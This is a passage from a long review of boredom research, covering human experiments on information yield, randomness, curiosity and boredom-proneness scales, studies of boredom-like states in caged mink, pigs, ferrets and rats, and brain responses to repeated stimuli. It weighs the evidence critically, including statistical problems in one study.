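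Researchers also disagree about arousal, meaning how alert and physically activated a person is. Trudel and colleagues report that studies of heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, are split almost evenly between high and low arousal, although people usually describe boredom as a low-arousal state. In one experiment, bored people's heart rates rose over time while their skin conductance fell. In another, people felt both more restless and more sleepy as they grew more bored.

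Tam and colleagues attribute the mixture to repeated failures to find something engaging. Someone who keeps struggling with a task may become frustrated, which raises arousal, while someone who turns to gloomy thoughts may become sad, which lowers it. They cite a study in which boredom was associated with more frustration when people felt they had little choice over their task, and with a more depressed mood when they felt they had more choice. They also predict that arousal will change from low to high in people who can't sustain their attention.

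Trudel and colleagues predict that arousal depends on how a person left the comfortable range, with monotony lowering it and an overwhelming task raising it. Wolff and colleagues point out that something other than boredom may affect a person's level of arousal. A student in an early lecture may be drowsy because of the hour, then become alert when she remembers the topic will be on the exam.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence is too weak to choose between them. In one study, researchers used changes in participants' heart rates to decide when to ask about their feelings. No emotion had a distinctive physical pattern. Boredom more often accompanied low arousal, but the most common cluster of bodily changes during boredom included a raised heart rate. Defining boredom by either high or low arousal would therefore exclude many episodes that people call boredom.

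### What boredom-proneness scales measure

In 1986, the psychologists Farmer and Sundberg published the Boredom Proneness Scale, a questionnaire that became the leading measure of the trait. Researchers have since disagreed about how many factors it contains. A factor is a group of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, which suggests that the answers have a common source. Two often proposed factors are a need for outside stimulation and difficulty keeping oneself interested. If these are distinct, two people can get the same total score for different reasons.

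In 2017, Struk and colleagues published a short boredom scale intended to measure a single factor. This makes the total score easier to interpret, but it doesn't show what the questions measure. They describe the trait as a person's capacity, or failure, to engage in satisfying activities, which is different from a tendency to become bored quickly.

Wolff and colleagues note that people with high boredom-proneness scores do not necessarily become bored soonest in a dull situation. The correlation between the trait and the state is only moderate. One reason may be that the original scale asks people whether they sit around with nothing to do, which could reflect boredom but also passivity, depression or unemployment.

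Tam and several coauthors reached a similar conclusion in a separate study of the common scales. They argue that high scorers see their lives as boring, and not simply because they feel bored more often or more intensely. This matters when researchers use the scores to study the effects of boredom, because a person who finds her life empty may be unhappy for reasons that have little to do with how she would react to a dull lecture.

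### Why the correlations don't show cause

People with high boredom-proneness scores are more likely to be depressed or anxious, to misuse alcohol and drugs, and to have gambling problems. They also report more everyday lapses of attention, such as pouring orange juice on their cereal. Trudel and colleagues infer from the links with mental health and addiction that a lasting failure to stay engaged affects well-being in the long term, which may be true, but the correlations can't establish it.

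Depression is the clearest example of the difficulty. Prolonged boredom might make people depressed. But depression also reduces interest in activities and makes it harder to concentrate, so it could just as easily make people bored. A lonely or restricted life could cause both. The boredom and depression questionnaires may also overlap, since a depressed person is likely to agree with a statement about sitting around with nothing to do.

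Wolff and colleagues describe a study in which statistical models that treated boredom and depression as separate fit people's answers better than a model that combined them. This is evidence that boredom is distinct from depression, but it doesn't show which comes first.

In a study that followed people over time, those whose sense of meaning in life increased tended to become less prone to boredom later. This order makes it less likely that the fall in boredom proneness caused the increase in meaning. But a new job or relationship could have caused both changes, affecting their sense of meaning first.

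People might likewise gamble to escape boredom. Or regular gambling could raise the level of excitement a person needs, making ordinary activities dull. Tam and colleagues suggest that long exposure to rewarding and highly engaging tasks might have this effect, though they say the idea needs more research. Impulsive people might also be more likely both to gamble and to become bored.

The link with attention lapses has the same problem. A person who struggles to concentrate will find it hard to engage with many activities, and a bored person has less reason to concentrate. Hunter and Eastwood's results suggest that boredom and attention lapses can each affect the other within a single session, but they don't show how a lifelong tendency develops.

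Experiments can show that making people bored changes what they do next, as in the studies where bored people give themselves electric shocks. But researchers can't assign people to be boredom-prone, and if boredom-proneness scales mostly measure dissatisfaction with life, the trait is more than frequent boredom. The effects of temporary boredom are therefore weak evidence about what the trait causes.

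Treatment trials could provide better evidence on whether boredom contributes to depression. Tam and colleagues predict that attention training would help people who are often bored because they can't concentrate, while people who lack a satisfying occupation would benefit more from finding one. If researchers randomly assigned people to these treatments and boredom fell before depression did, that would support a causal role for boredom. They would still have to check that the treatment hadn't relieved the depression in some other way.

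### Exploring more or failing to settle

Seiler and Dan report that the correlation between trait boredom and trait curiosity has ranged from about −0.3 to +0.5 across studies, so boredom-prone people were somewhat less curious than others in some studies and more curious in others. If boredom and curiosity were opposite ends of one scale, people who were often bored would rarely be curious. Even at a correlation of +0.5, differences in one trait account for only a quarter of the variation in the other, so a person's score on one is a poor predictor of their score on the other.

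Seiler and Dan conclude that the traits can exist together, and the range of results supports this. But if the traits were unrelated, most large studies should find correlations close to zero, and the reported correlations vary widely. Differences between the questionnaires may be part of the reason. A scale that asks whether people look for new experiences might pick up the restlessness of boredom, while one that asks whether they enjoy learning might not. Personality also complicates the relationship. In one study, people who were more open to new experiences were more curious but less prone to boredom.

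Seiler and Dan predict that someone with high trait boredom and low trait curiosity would know a little about many unrelated subjects, while someone with low trait boredom and high trait curiosity would know a few subjects in depth. A person high in both traits would have broad, well-connected knowledge, and a person low in both would have narrow, poorly connected knowledge.

Seiler and Dan find some support for their view in a study of how people browsed an online encyclopedia. Some people jumped between very different articles, which Seiler and Dan attribute to boredom, while others moved among closely related ones, which they attribute to curiosity. This is their interpretation, and someone with many strong interests could also jump between articles. A direct test would measure both traits and map what people know, for example by asking them how closely pairs of words are related.

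Other evidence suggests that boredom-prone people want to explore but often do it badly. They express a stronger preference for novelty, and at least one study found that boredom proneness predicts exploration. Yet Danckert and Elpidorou describe a "failure to launch", in which boredom-prone people recognise that they should do something else but often don't start anything worthwhile. A 2021 study by Yakobi and Danckert linked boredom proneness to noisy decision-making rather than to risk-taking. Noisy choices can look like exploration because they lead a person to try more options, even if the person isn't looking for anything in particular and learns little.

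Boredom-prone people's minds also wander more, and Wolff and colleagues report that the link is stronger for spontaneous than for deliberate wandering. That is more consistent with a failure to settle than with a systematic search for something new. But Wolff and colleagues also report that boredom-prone people scored lower on a measure of trait disengagement, so despite being easily distracted, they may find it harder than others to give up what they are doing.

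## Why both repetition and pure randomness bore people

If boredom is a response to learning little, then both repetition and pure randomness should cause it. People soon learn all they can from a repeating source, and they can learn nothing from a purely random one except that it is random. A simpler idea is that people want variety, in which case repetition would bore them but randomness would not. Experiments need to test randomness to separate these ideas, because both predict that repetition will be boring.

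### Three guessing games

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, asked 25 Princeton undergraduates to predict numbers between 0 and 100 from a virtual machine. The closer the prediction, the more points they earned. Each student played 24 games of 30 trials over about an hour, stopping regularly to rate how bored they were. There were three kinds of game:

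- In Certain games, the machine displayed its number before the student made a prediction, so there was nothing to work out.
- In Gaussian games, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, following a bell curve. Students saw each number only after predicting it, and they could improve by learning the average.
- In Random games, every number was equally likely, and students again saw it only after predicting it.

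To see how the yield differs, suppose the numbers in a Gaussian game have an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and a student starts by guessing 50.

| Game | Typical error on first guess | Typical error after ten numbers | Boredom rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | 0 | Highest |
| Gaussian | 30 | 8.4 | Lowest |
| Random | 25 | 25 | In between |

Most of the improvement in the Gaussian game comes immediately. A student who saw a single number and guessed it again would have a typical error of about 11, and the noise floor is 8. In the Random game, the student can't do better than guessing 50 every time.

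The last column shows the ratings Geana and colleagues found, and the order was the same early and late in the session. Information yield explains why the Gaussian games were the least boring, but not why the Certain games were more boring than the Random ones, since the yield was close to zero in both. A simple wish for variety doesn't explain the order either, because the Random games had the widest spread of numbers and should have been the least boring.

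Geana and colleagues also found that students were less bored in games where their prediction error changed more. The relationship accounted for 26% of the variation in boredom, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The analysis pooled the three kinds of game, so it may mostly reflect the differences in the table. It also measured learning by averaging the change in error from each trial to the next. If $e_1$ is the error on the first trial and the changes keep their signs, everything between the first and last trials cancels out:

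$$\frac{(e_1-e_2)+(e_2-e_3)+\dots+(e_{29}-e_{30})}{29}=\frac{e_1-e_{30}}{29}$$

One lucky guess at the end could therefore make it look as though a student had learned a lot.

### Quitting the game that pays best

In a second experiment, 20 students could press a button at any time to abandon a game and start another. Games could last up to 100 trials, but nobody finished one. The session lasted about 50 minutes no matter how many games a student played. Students stayed longest in the Gaussian games, and the time they spent in Certain and Random games did not differ reliably.

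Students had a reason to leave the Random games even if they weren't bored. Those games paid the worst, and the next game was equally likely to be of any kind, so leaving would raise a student's expected score. Quitting the Certain games is better evidence of boredom, because those games paid the best and students who left one were giving up points. They weren't giving up much money, since the bonus for the whole session was at most $7. Geana and colleagues didn't ask these students how bored they were, so the link between boredom and quitting depends on comparing them with the students in the first experiment.

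Students can also recognise Certain games more easily. They see the answer on the screen and know at once that there is nothing to learn, but they can't tell from a single number whether a game is Gaussian or Random. It is unclear whether they acted on this difference, because Geana and colleagues report that students quit after one trial more often in Certain games than in either other kind, but then report that the rates for Certain and Random games were indistinguishable.

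A test's degrees of freedom depend on how many people took part, and several of the paper's reported values don't match its samples. With 20 students, a paired comparison of two games should have 19 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 23, which would require 24 students. The comparison of all three games should have 2 and 38, but the paper reports 2 and 69, which is what 24 students would give if the analysis treated their 72 averages as coming from 72 different people. In the first experiment, 25 students should give 2 and 48, but the paper reports 2 and 60. These may be typing errors, or the description may leave out some participants. Either way, the exact significance levels are hard to trust, and the samples were small.

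### What people expect to do next

The third experiment kept the task the same and varied the activity that followed. Forty students spent 20 minutes on a gambling task in which they chose between two options, after seeing three payouts from one and a single payout from the other. Geana and colleagues told them beforehand what they would do next and reminded them three times. Ten students expected an interesting video, and ten expected to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. The rest expected a colour-matching game or more gambling.

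Students who were looking forward to the video found the gambling more boring than students who were going to count words did, and the other students fell in between. The gambling task had the same information yield for everyone, so boredom can't depend on yield alone. As with the half-finished Lego puzzle in the previous section, people seem to compare what they are doing with what they could be doing. Perhaps they compare yields, but the video was probably also more fun than counting words, so we can't tell from this experiment whether yield or fun made the difference.

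Students who were more bored also chose the less familiar option more often, but only in games where they had six choices to make and could use what they learned. When they had only one choice to make, the relationship was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that bored people look for useful information and aren't merely careless, since carelessness should affect single choices too. However, students who were more bored also chose more randomly in the longer games, so carelessness may partly explain the result.

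### Random pictures are better than one picture

In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) ran larger experiments on monotony. Participants repeatedly chose between two buttons that each showed a picture of an ordinary object. One button always showed the same picture, and the other drew pictures at random from a library of 449. Neither choice earned a reward. Within a few dozen trials, people were choosing the varied button about 80% of the time.

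Two groups of students tested in the laboratory showed the preference, and a group tested online showed it more weakly. It also appeared when the buttons played spoken words instead of showing pictures. In the second laboratory group, people who reported more boredom avoided the monotonous button more, with a correlation of 0.32.

The researchers then gave 148 people 13 pairs of libraries containing between 1 and 64 pictures. People preferred the larger library, but the strength of their preference didn't depend only on the ratio between the sizes. They preferred 8 pictures over 1 more strongly than 64 over 8, although both ratios are 8 to 1.

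The entropy of the libraries doesn't explain this, because the difference is 3 bits in both cases. Seiler and colleagues therefore calculated the entropy of the pictures each person had actually seen. After ten draws from each library, this averages about 3.2 bits for the library of 64, 2.4 bits for the library of 8, and zero for the single picture. The difference is then about 2.4 bits between 8 pictures and 1, but only 0.8 bits between 64 and 8. A model based on this experienced entropy and each person's habitual preference for one side predicted up to 77% of choices.

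These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people respond to information yield. The varied button is a random source, since seeing a teapot doesn't help anyone predict the next picture. Once people know what each button does, they have little left to learn from either. Yet they preferred the more random button, and this preference showed no sign of reversing as the libraries grew.

But people can choose one button over another without finding it interesting. On average, they rated their boredom at 35% before the task and 91% after it. That rise doesn't show how boring the random pictures were on their own, because everyone also saw the monotonous ones. People who prefer random pictures of recognisable objects to a single repeated picture might still prefer almost anything to television static.

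### Too easy, too hard and impossible

Researchers can also test the claim by varying how much of a task people can master. In *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom*, Struk, Scholer and Danckert (2021) had 194 students play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. They told the students that the computer's strategy could be beaten, but half of the students won every round and half lost every round, whatever they played.

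Winners rated their boredom at 54 out of 100 on average, and losers rated theirs at 40. But boredom was highest among people who felt either very much in control or hardly in control at all. The relationship was weak, because feelings of control accounted for only about 9% of the variation in boredom.

Trudel and colleagues cite this as evidence that impenetrable information bores people as well as monotony does, though they acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. It also doesn't test randomness, because losing every round is as predictable as winning every round, even if the loser can't work out why they keep losing.

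The second experiment is more relevant because the computer played at random. Some of the 82 students heard that it was random, and the others again heard that it had a strategy they could exploit. Everyone then played 80 rounds and won about a third of them. Students who knew the computer was random rated their boredom at 43 on average, compared with 28 for those who thought there was a pattern. The second group was also more frustrated.

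Both groups actually gained the same amount of information, but they expected to gain different amounts. This could help explain why Geana and colleagues' Random games were less boring than the Certain ones. Students watching apparently random numbers can hope to find a pattern, unlike students who already have the answer. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes related findings that people become curious partly because they think they are likely to learn something.

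But expected learning may not be the whole explanation. The students who believed in a pattern also cared more about winning, and people who cared more were less bored. When Struk and colleagues accounted for how much people cared about winning in the second experiment, the curved relationship between control and boredom was no longer statistically significant.

Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson instead varied the difficulty of a simulated air traffic control task. Trudel and colleagues report that people were most bored when the task was very easy or very hard. Frustration kept rising with difficulty, so people were not simply using "bored" to mean "frustrated". Westgate (2018), in *Why Boredom is Interesting*, attributes both kinds of boredom to failures of attention.

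A task that is too hard for one person is a little like the Finnish radio play described earlier, because someone else could learn its structure. The result supports the idea that boredom depends on what a particular person can learn. It is weaker evidence about pure randomness, because randomness may be easy to watch rather than overwhelming.

### What infants look at

Researchers can gauge infants' interest by measuring how long they look at something. In 2012, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin reported that infants paid most attention to visual sequences that were neither too simple nor too complex, which they called the Goldilocks effect. The finding fits the idea that people lose interest both when there is nothing left to learn and when there is too much to make sense of.

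A preference for moderate complexity may not be a preference for learning. An infant might look away from a complex sequence because it is tiring, even if the infant could learn it with more time. A better test compares patterns that infants can learn with patterns they can't. In 2011, Gerken and colleagues found that 17-month-olds attended longer to a learnable grammatical pattern than to an unlearnable one.

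Looking away could also be habituation, without any unpleasant feeling. These studies suggest that sensitivity to learnability begins early, but they can't show that it causes boredom.

### Do people follow their progress?

Ten and colleagues tested whether adults use their progress to choose what to learn. Participants chose among three learnable guessing games and one random game. The researchers modeled these choices using how often a person had guessed correctly in the last 15 trials of a game and how much their accuracy had changed during those trials. For more than 70% of participants, this model fitted better than models that used only one of the two measures.

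Some people were drawn mainly to games they often got wrong, and after about 80 trials they increasingly chose the random game over the hardest learnable one. In this they resembled an agent that receives a prediction-error bonus. Others mostly chose games at which they were improving, and they spent less time on the random game. In this second group, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of the first.

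The evidence doesn't establish that following progress caused the better results. Anyone who masters a hard game must have kept playing it while improving, and this may appear in the model as an attraction to progress. *The Curious U* also notes that there is no agreed formula for learning progress, and Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, call for new experiments to distinguish between the versions.

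Even someone who follows progress can mistake luck for learning. Suppose a person compares their first 7 guesses in the random game with their next 8. Each guess has a 50% chance of being right, so there is no real progress. But accuracy on the two sets will typically differ by about 26 percentage points. The person could easily see an improvement of that size and decide the game was worth another try.

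Participants also didn't strongly avoid tasks they found easy. Those who could choose games freely spent 33% of their time on the easiest one, more than the 25% expected by chance. They may have wanted to finish the required 250 trials with as little effort as possible, since their pay didn't depend on performance. Still, anyone strongly averse to low yield should have moved on after mastering the game.

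In the study by Poli and colleagues, people deciding where to go next considered both how much progress they expected to make and how new the place looked. Novelty can therefore attract people to a place before they have evidence that they can learn from it.

### Why randomness can hold people's interest

People sometimes want to know how something turned out, even if the answer won't help them later. In a computer game described in *Episodic curiosity for avoiding asteroids* (Holm, Wadenholt and Schrater, 2019), players steered a spaceship away from an asteroid that disappeared from view before it arrived. They had to wait if they wanted to find out whether they had avoided it.

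Players' accuracy levelled off about halfway through the game, but they kept asking for results at roughly the same rate. They asked most often when they were least sure what had happened. Requests fell somewhat in the earliest trials, so learning probably explains some of them. But players were also willing to wait for information that was no longer improving their performance.

Holm and colleagues call this episodic curiosity. They didn't measure boredom, but a similar motive might make Random games less boring than Certain ones, because students in a Random game find out at the end of every trial how close their guess was, while students in a Certain game already know.

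Novelty can also hold people's interest in a random source. People in the cash-prize experiment kept returning to the random images, and when Modirshanechi and colleagues compared models in which people sought novelty, surprise or information gain, novelty explained their choices best. Someone who wanted only to learn how the region worked would have had less reason to keep going back.

Novelty and surprise are different. A random number between 0 and 100 may be surprising, in the sense that a person didn't expect it, without being new. A picture can be new even if the person expected to see an unfamiliar picture. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) found that novelty explained how people explored before they found their first reward, while surprise affected how fast they learned.

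This distinction may reconcile some of the results. A large library of random pictures provides plenty of novelty, and people preferred it to a single picture. Random numbers provide very little novelty, and students found them more boring than numbers with a pattern.

### How well the claim survives

If low information yield causes boredom, it should also explain why boredom increases over time. In Geana and colleagues' first experiment, boredom rose during all three kinds of game. It rose in the Gaussian games because students had learned most of what they could within a few trials. The Random games might have become more boring as students lost hope of finding a pattern. But students had nothing to learn on any trial of a Certain game, so their boredom should have stayed the same if it depended only on the current yield.

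Perhaps boredom builds up while the yield is low. Students may also have grown tired, which would make any of the games harder to enjoy. Boredom was also higher in later games, and the yield could partly explain this. After a dozen games, students would have known all three kinds and learned little from another.

The evidence therefore fits better with the idea that boredom depends on how much people *expect* to learn, how that compares with their alternatives, and how long the situation has lasted, rather than only on how much they are learning at the moment. Even this account leaves out the appeal of new pictures and unanswered questions, which can make a random source less boring without making it more informative.

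Researchers could test how much of the difference in boredom between the Random and Certain games comes from false hope by telling half of the students in the Random games that there is no pattern to find. If false hope explains the difference, those students should become almost as bored as students in the Certain games. If they are still less bored, the small uncertainty in each trial is a more likely explanation.

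## Boredom in captive animals

Mink in bare wire cages spend part of the day lying still with their eyes open. They may be bored, but they may also be depressed, frightened or resting, and they can't tell researchers which. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) give an example of how easily researchers can disagree about such behaviour. One paper described a group of piglets in plain pens as bored, and another, by one of the same researchers, described the same piglets as apathetic. Both papers relied mostly on the piglets' inactivity and limited range of behaviour.

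The living conditions of captive animals are one reason researchers suspect the animals get bored. Hintze, Heigl and Winckler (2024), in *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs*, note that the housing of many farm, laboratory and zoo animals resembles the conditions that bore people. Meagher and Mason compare captive animals with prisoners serving life sentences, who still see and hear things but can't leave surroundings that hardly change.

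In the early 1990s, Françoise Wemelsfelder treated animal boredom as a loss of active engagement with the surroundings, and discussed it as a cause of repetitive behaviour such as pacing. Many other researchers have treated boredom as a wish for new stimulation. The difference matters most when boredom lasts. An animal that gradually loses the ability to engage might seek stimulation at first, but later ignore it and look apathetic.

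Burn (2017), in *Bestial boredom*, proposes identifying boredom by looking for drowsiness and restlessness in the same animal. On this account, dull surroundings can't keep an animal at a comfortable level of arousal, so it becomes drowsy without being tired and tries to rouse itself by any means available. Both signs are needed because restlessness alone could come from excitement, frustration or pain, and lying awake could be contented rest.

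### Offering animals things they should dislike

Meagher and Mason tested for boredom by offering animals a wide range of stimuli, some of them unpleasant. A bored animal wants almost any stimulation, so it should show more interest in all the stimuli, while an apathetic animal should show less. Anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that often accompanies depression, should mainly reduce interest in rewards. A barren cage might also make an animal more sensitive to rewards without boring it.

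| State | Unpleasant things | Neutral things | Rewarding things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | More interest | More interest | More interest |
| Apathy | Less interest | Less interest | Less interest |
| Anhedonia | Normal interest | Normal or less interest | Less interest |
| Greater sensitivity to reward | Normal interest | Normal interest | More interest |

Fear could hide boredom by making an animal slow to touch an object. But a frightened animal should keep watching the object, so Meagher and Mason measured looking as well as touching. They also recorded signs of fear, such as retreating and screaming.

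Researchers tested 29 mink, about ten months old, on a research farm in Michigan. For seven months, 16 of the mink had lived in bare cages measuring 75 by 60 cm. The other 13 had the same kind of cage plus a tunnel to a compartment twice as wide, with running water, shelves and objects such as rubber dog toys. The researchers added new objects to it every month.

Each test lasted five minutes. The unpleasant stimuli were a puff of air, an eagle's silhouette, bobcat urine and a glove people wore to handle the mink. The neutral ones were a plastic bottle, a maraca, peppermint scent and a scented candle. The rewarding ones were a moving toothbrush, which mink chase, and, for males only, faeces from a female.

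Across both groups, the mink took an average of 1.5 seconds to touch the toothbrush, 10 seconds to make contact in the air-puff test and 89 seconds to touch the glove. Mink from bare cages were quicker to touch all three kinds of stimulus, including the unpleasant ones. They also tended to look at and touch the stimuli for longer, but when Meagher and Mason analysed each kind separately, this difference was reliable only for neutral stimuli. These mink also ate more treats, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

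Apathy or anhedonia would produce the opposite results, and greater sensitivity to reward can't explain the extra interest in neutral things. The two groups did not differ reliably in signs of fear.

It is less clear that the mink were seeking *unpleasant* stimulation. They spent an average of 183 of the 300 seconds touching the bobcat urine, longer than anything except the toothbrush, and they rarely showed fear of it. They touched the air-puff stimulus for longer than the candle. The glove is the best example of something the mink disliked, but both groups explored it and other frightening things fairly readily. In a follow-up study, *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates* (Meagher, Campbell and Mason, 2017), housing made the most difference to the mink's responses to moderately interesting things.

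Hintze and colleagues found the same difficulty in pigs. They classified twelve stimuli as positive, ambiguous or negative, then reclassified five after seeing how 39 pigs reacted. Individual pigs also reacted differently from one another. Ten of the 19 young sows touched a fan that was supposed to be unpleasant, compared with five of the 20 piglets. Ideally, researchers would check their stimuli on animals that were neither bored nor unusually contented, but they can't identify those animals without a test for boredom.

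### Bored, or short of alternatives?

The two groups of mink may have differed in what else they could do. Meagher and Mason cancelled a test if attractions in the other compartment distracted an enriched mink from returning to its home cage. If enriched mink could still hear running water or remember their toys, a plastic bottle had to compete with these for their attention. This could produce the same results even if neither group felt bad. Enriched mink had also met many new objects, so they may have become used to novelty in general.

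Seiler and Dan similarly object that bored and curious animals both seek stimulation. They recommend first validating such tests in people, who can report whether they are bored or curious. Meagher and colleagues' definition of boredom requires a negative state, but their evidence that the state is negative comes from outside the test. Mink value the enriched cages and show less physiological stress in them. Life in the bare cages was therefore probably worse, though not necessarily because it was boring.

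An animal may also approach quickly because a test offers something its home doesn't. In *Effects of access to a well-resourced environment on dairy calf cognition* (2025), calves without access to a larger, better-equipped pen were quicker to approach a milk bottle. The paper interprets this as greater sensitivity to reward, but notes that the test arena was these calves' only chance to run.

Another test for a negative state is whether an animal expects the worst from an ambiguous cue. Earlier studies often found more pessimism in animals that had lost their enrichment. *Effects of enrichment removal on cognitive judgement bias of mice* (2026) found no such effect in either of two tasks. The researchers had left each cage's plastic tunnel in place, so perhaps the mice had not lost enough to change their expectations.

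### What the later experiments found

Meagher and colleagues repeated the mink experiment with 20 males. Those in bare cages again spent longer touching the stimuli overall, but they were no quicker to touch them and ate no more treats. Most of the males had just spent ten days with regular opportunities to mate, which may have relieved boredom in both groups.

Growing up in a bare cage might permanently change how a mink explores, and the tests would then measure a trait instead of a passing state. To check this, Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021) moved 15 of 30 males to enriched cages after seven months in cages with only a ball and a shelf, as they report in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*. They tested the mink again about six days later. The mink that had moved spent less time touching the stimuli, so at least part of their earlier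 interest was reversible. Again, the move did not affect how quickly they made contact or how many treats they ate.

Later work has replicated the original experiment's result for time in contact, but not its clearest result, the speed of approach. A quick change in behaviour after mink move to new cages is easier to explain by boredom than by long-term depression, though it would also occur if the new cages gave them better things to do.

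In *Does 'playtime' reduce stimulus-seeking and other boredom-like behaviour in laboratory ferrets?*, Burn, Raffle and Bizley partly avoided this problem by testing every animal in the same home cage. Fourteen female ferrets each had an extra hour of play on three consecutive mornings, with tunnels, balls, paper sacks and a familiar person. In another week, they stayed in the cage while other ferrets played. The researchers observed them the morning after the last session.

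After play, the ferrets spent less time touching an empty bottle, an empty tea strainer and two unpleasant-smelling stimuli. Their interest in mouse bedding and a ball with a bell did not change. Burn and colleagues conclude that the ferrets had become choosier, since tired ferrets should have lost interest in the attractive things too. The ferrets also lay awake less and screeched less after play.

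Burn and colleagues had classed sleeping, sitting and standing still as signs of low arousal and expected them to become less common after play, but these behaviours became more common. The explanation that the ferrets were relaxed is reasonable, but it was proposed only after the results were known. The observer also knew which ferrets had played, and the videos intended for a blind check were too dark to use.

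In *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (Burn, Ng and Parker, 2025), 20 rats dug for small rewards in pairs of containers. They received a new pair every two minutes, with sensory cues that either varied or stayed the same. The Royal Veterinary College highlighted that the rats tried to escape more often in the repetitive version, but Burn, Ng and Parker conclude that the results don't clearly show that variety reduces all the main signs of boredom. One possible reason is that even repetitive digging was exciting compared with life in a laboratory cage.

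### Pacing and lying awake

Stereotypic behaviour is a movement that an animal repeats with no apparent purpose, such as pacing the same route along a cage wall. It is common in barren housing. In Meagher and colleagues' experiment, mink in bare cages did this in 7.0% of observations, compared with 0.9% for mink in enriched housing.

Boredom is only one possible cause of repetitive behavior in captive animals. An animal may pace because the cage prevents it from doing something it strongly wants to do, such as ranging over a territory. Changes in the parts of the brain that start and stop actions can also make an animal repeat the same movements. A habit that began in frustration may then continue after the animal moves to a better cage.

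A keeper can't judge how bored a mink is from how much it paces. In the original experiment, the mink that paced most were, if anything, less interested in new things, whereas bored mink should be more interested. One explanation is that pacing provides stimulation and so relieves boredom. But the replication found no relationship between pacing and interest in new things, and neither did Polanco and colleagues when they pooled all three groups (79 mink). Boredom might still cause some pacing, because if pacing also relieves boredom, the two effects could cancel out in a correlation.

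Lying awake seemed a more promising sign of boredom. In the first two experiments, mink that lay awake more also showed greater interest in some stimuli, though often only if they lived in enriched cages. The pooled analysis did not confirm this link, and in Polanco and colleagues' experiment, mink lay awake more after moving to better cages.

Owners may also be relying on doubtful signs of boredom. MRCVSonline reports that pet owners distinguished boredom in ferrets from other emotions mainly by unusually long sleep and scratching at the walls. But the laboratory ferrets slept more after play, and mink that scratched repeatedly at their cages showed no more interest in stimuli than other mink.

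### Why enrichment wears off

*Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)* defines environmental enrichment as changes to an animal's surroundings or care that are relevant to the biology of its species. It can be as simple as a ball or as elaborate as a pool. Some enrichment offers shelter or rest, so not all of it is a treatment for boredom.

A new ball attracts an animal partly because it is new. Stimulus satiation and habituation reduce this interest, so keepers take objects away and bring them back later, or replace them with new ones. In *Early life stress-induced depression reveals distinct region-specific modulation of unfolded protein response* (2026), for example, researchers changed rats' toys, tubes and shreddable objects every week.

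If mammals lose interest in a toy faster each time it returns, much as the mealworm pupae responded for less time to a repeated stimulus, then four toys used in rotation should each hold an animal's interest for less time on every round. New objects avoid this problem, unless the animal gets used to novelty itself.

Keepers can also offer something that reacts to what the animal does. Mink watched the moving toothbrush for an average of 274 of the 300 seconds, more than any other stimulus, and mink from both kinds of housing were equally interested. Five minutes is too short to know whether they would still chase it a month later.

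Simple objects can remain useful after their novelty wears off. In *Benefits of a Ball and Chain*, Meagher, Ahloy Dallaire and colleagues (2014) gave young mink on three farms two balls and a hanging chain or piece of hose. These mink showed several signs of better welfare or productivity than siblings without the objects. A mink may value a familiar hose because it can still pull and chew it.

Brief enrichment could also harm animals if it makes the home cage seem duller by comparison. Burn and colleagues cite research on primates that behaved more abnormally when they returned from a playroom to barren cages. The ferrets in their own study did not react this way, but those ferrets returned to large cages with company, tunnels and boxes.

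### Variety, control and foraging

Variety can relieve monotony, but animals don't benefit from every kind of unpredictability. Lecorps and Weary (2024), in *Animal affect, welfare and the Bayesian brain*, describe experiments in which rats that could predict electric shocks developed less stress-related disease than rats that received the same number of shocks without warning. An animal may therefore benefit from knowing when something unpleasant will happen and still be bored by a day with no surprises. A keeper could vary the toys but clean the cage at a fixed time.

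Rats that could press a lever to stop shocks were also less likely to become ill than rats that received the same number of shocks but had no control over them. This is evidence about stress, and it may not apply to boredom. Researchers could test whether it does by letting one animal decide when its surroundings change and giving a second animal the same changes at the same times. If control matters for boredom, the second animal should afterwards show more interest in a bottle or an unfamiliar scent than the first.

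Foraging gives an animal both variety and control, because the animal chooses where to search and doesn't know what it will find. Hintze and colleagues' pigs touched a mirror more often than anything else, but they spent the most time with silage and with peat containing corn kernels. The sessions lasted three minutes and the food was unfamiliar, so the results don't show how long foraging would hold a pig's interest. The rats' digging task is some evidence that searching for food can engage an animal even in repetitive surroundings, but the researchers offered this only as a possible explanation.

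The mink experiments can't separate these benefits, because enriched mink gained space, water, shelves and changing objects at once. Animals' choices are another guide, and they don't always favour stimulation. *Housing and Environmental Enrichment of the Domestic Ferret* describes an experiment in which ferrets pushed a weighted door to reach different kinds of enrichment. They worked hardest for places to rest, particularly hammocks, followed by water bowls, company, foraging and tunnels.

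## What happens in the brain during boredom and disengagement

A mink that keeps touching a plastic bottle may be bored or may just have nothing better to do, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. Brain recordings could help, but researchers have used them to study three different things: how the response to a repeated stimulus fades, what happens in people who feel bored, and what makes an animal abandon an activity. Results on one don't necessarily apply to the others.

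### How the response to a repeated stimulus fades

When the same picture appears twice, many neurons in the visual cortex fire less the second time. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression and disagree about its cause. The neurons may be temporarily less excitable, fewer of them may respond once the picture is familiar, or they may respond mainly to what the brain failed to predict. People often recognise a repeated picture faster than a new one, so a weaker response doesn't necessarily mean less interest. Visual neurons adapt to repeated stimuli even in anaesthetised animals, which means the weaker response doesn't require any feeling.

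Cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger best known for its role in reward, are more directly involved in motivation. In monkeys, many of these cells fire a brief burst when something unfamiliar appears. The burst shrinks as the stimulus becomes familiar, unless the stimulus has come to predict a reward. Kesner and colleagues think such bursts mark a stimulus as potentially important rather than as rewarding. Dopamine also rises before mice choose an unpleasant stimulus, which is consistent with that view.

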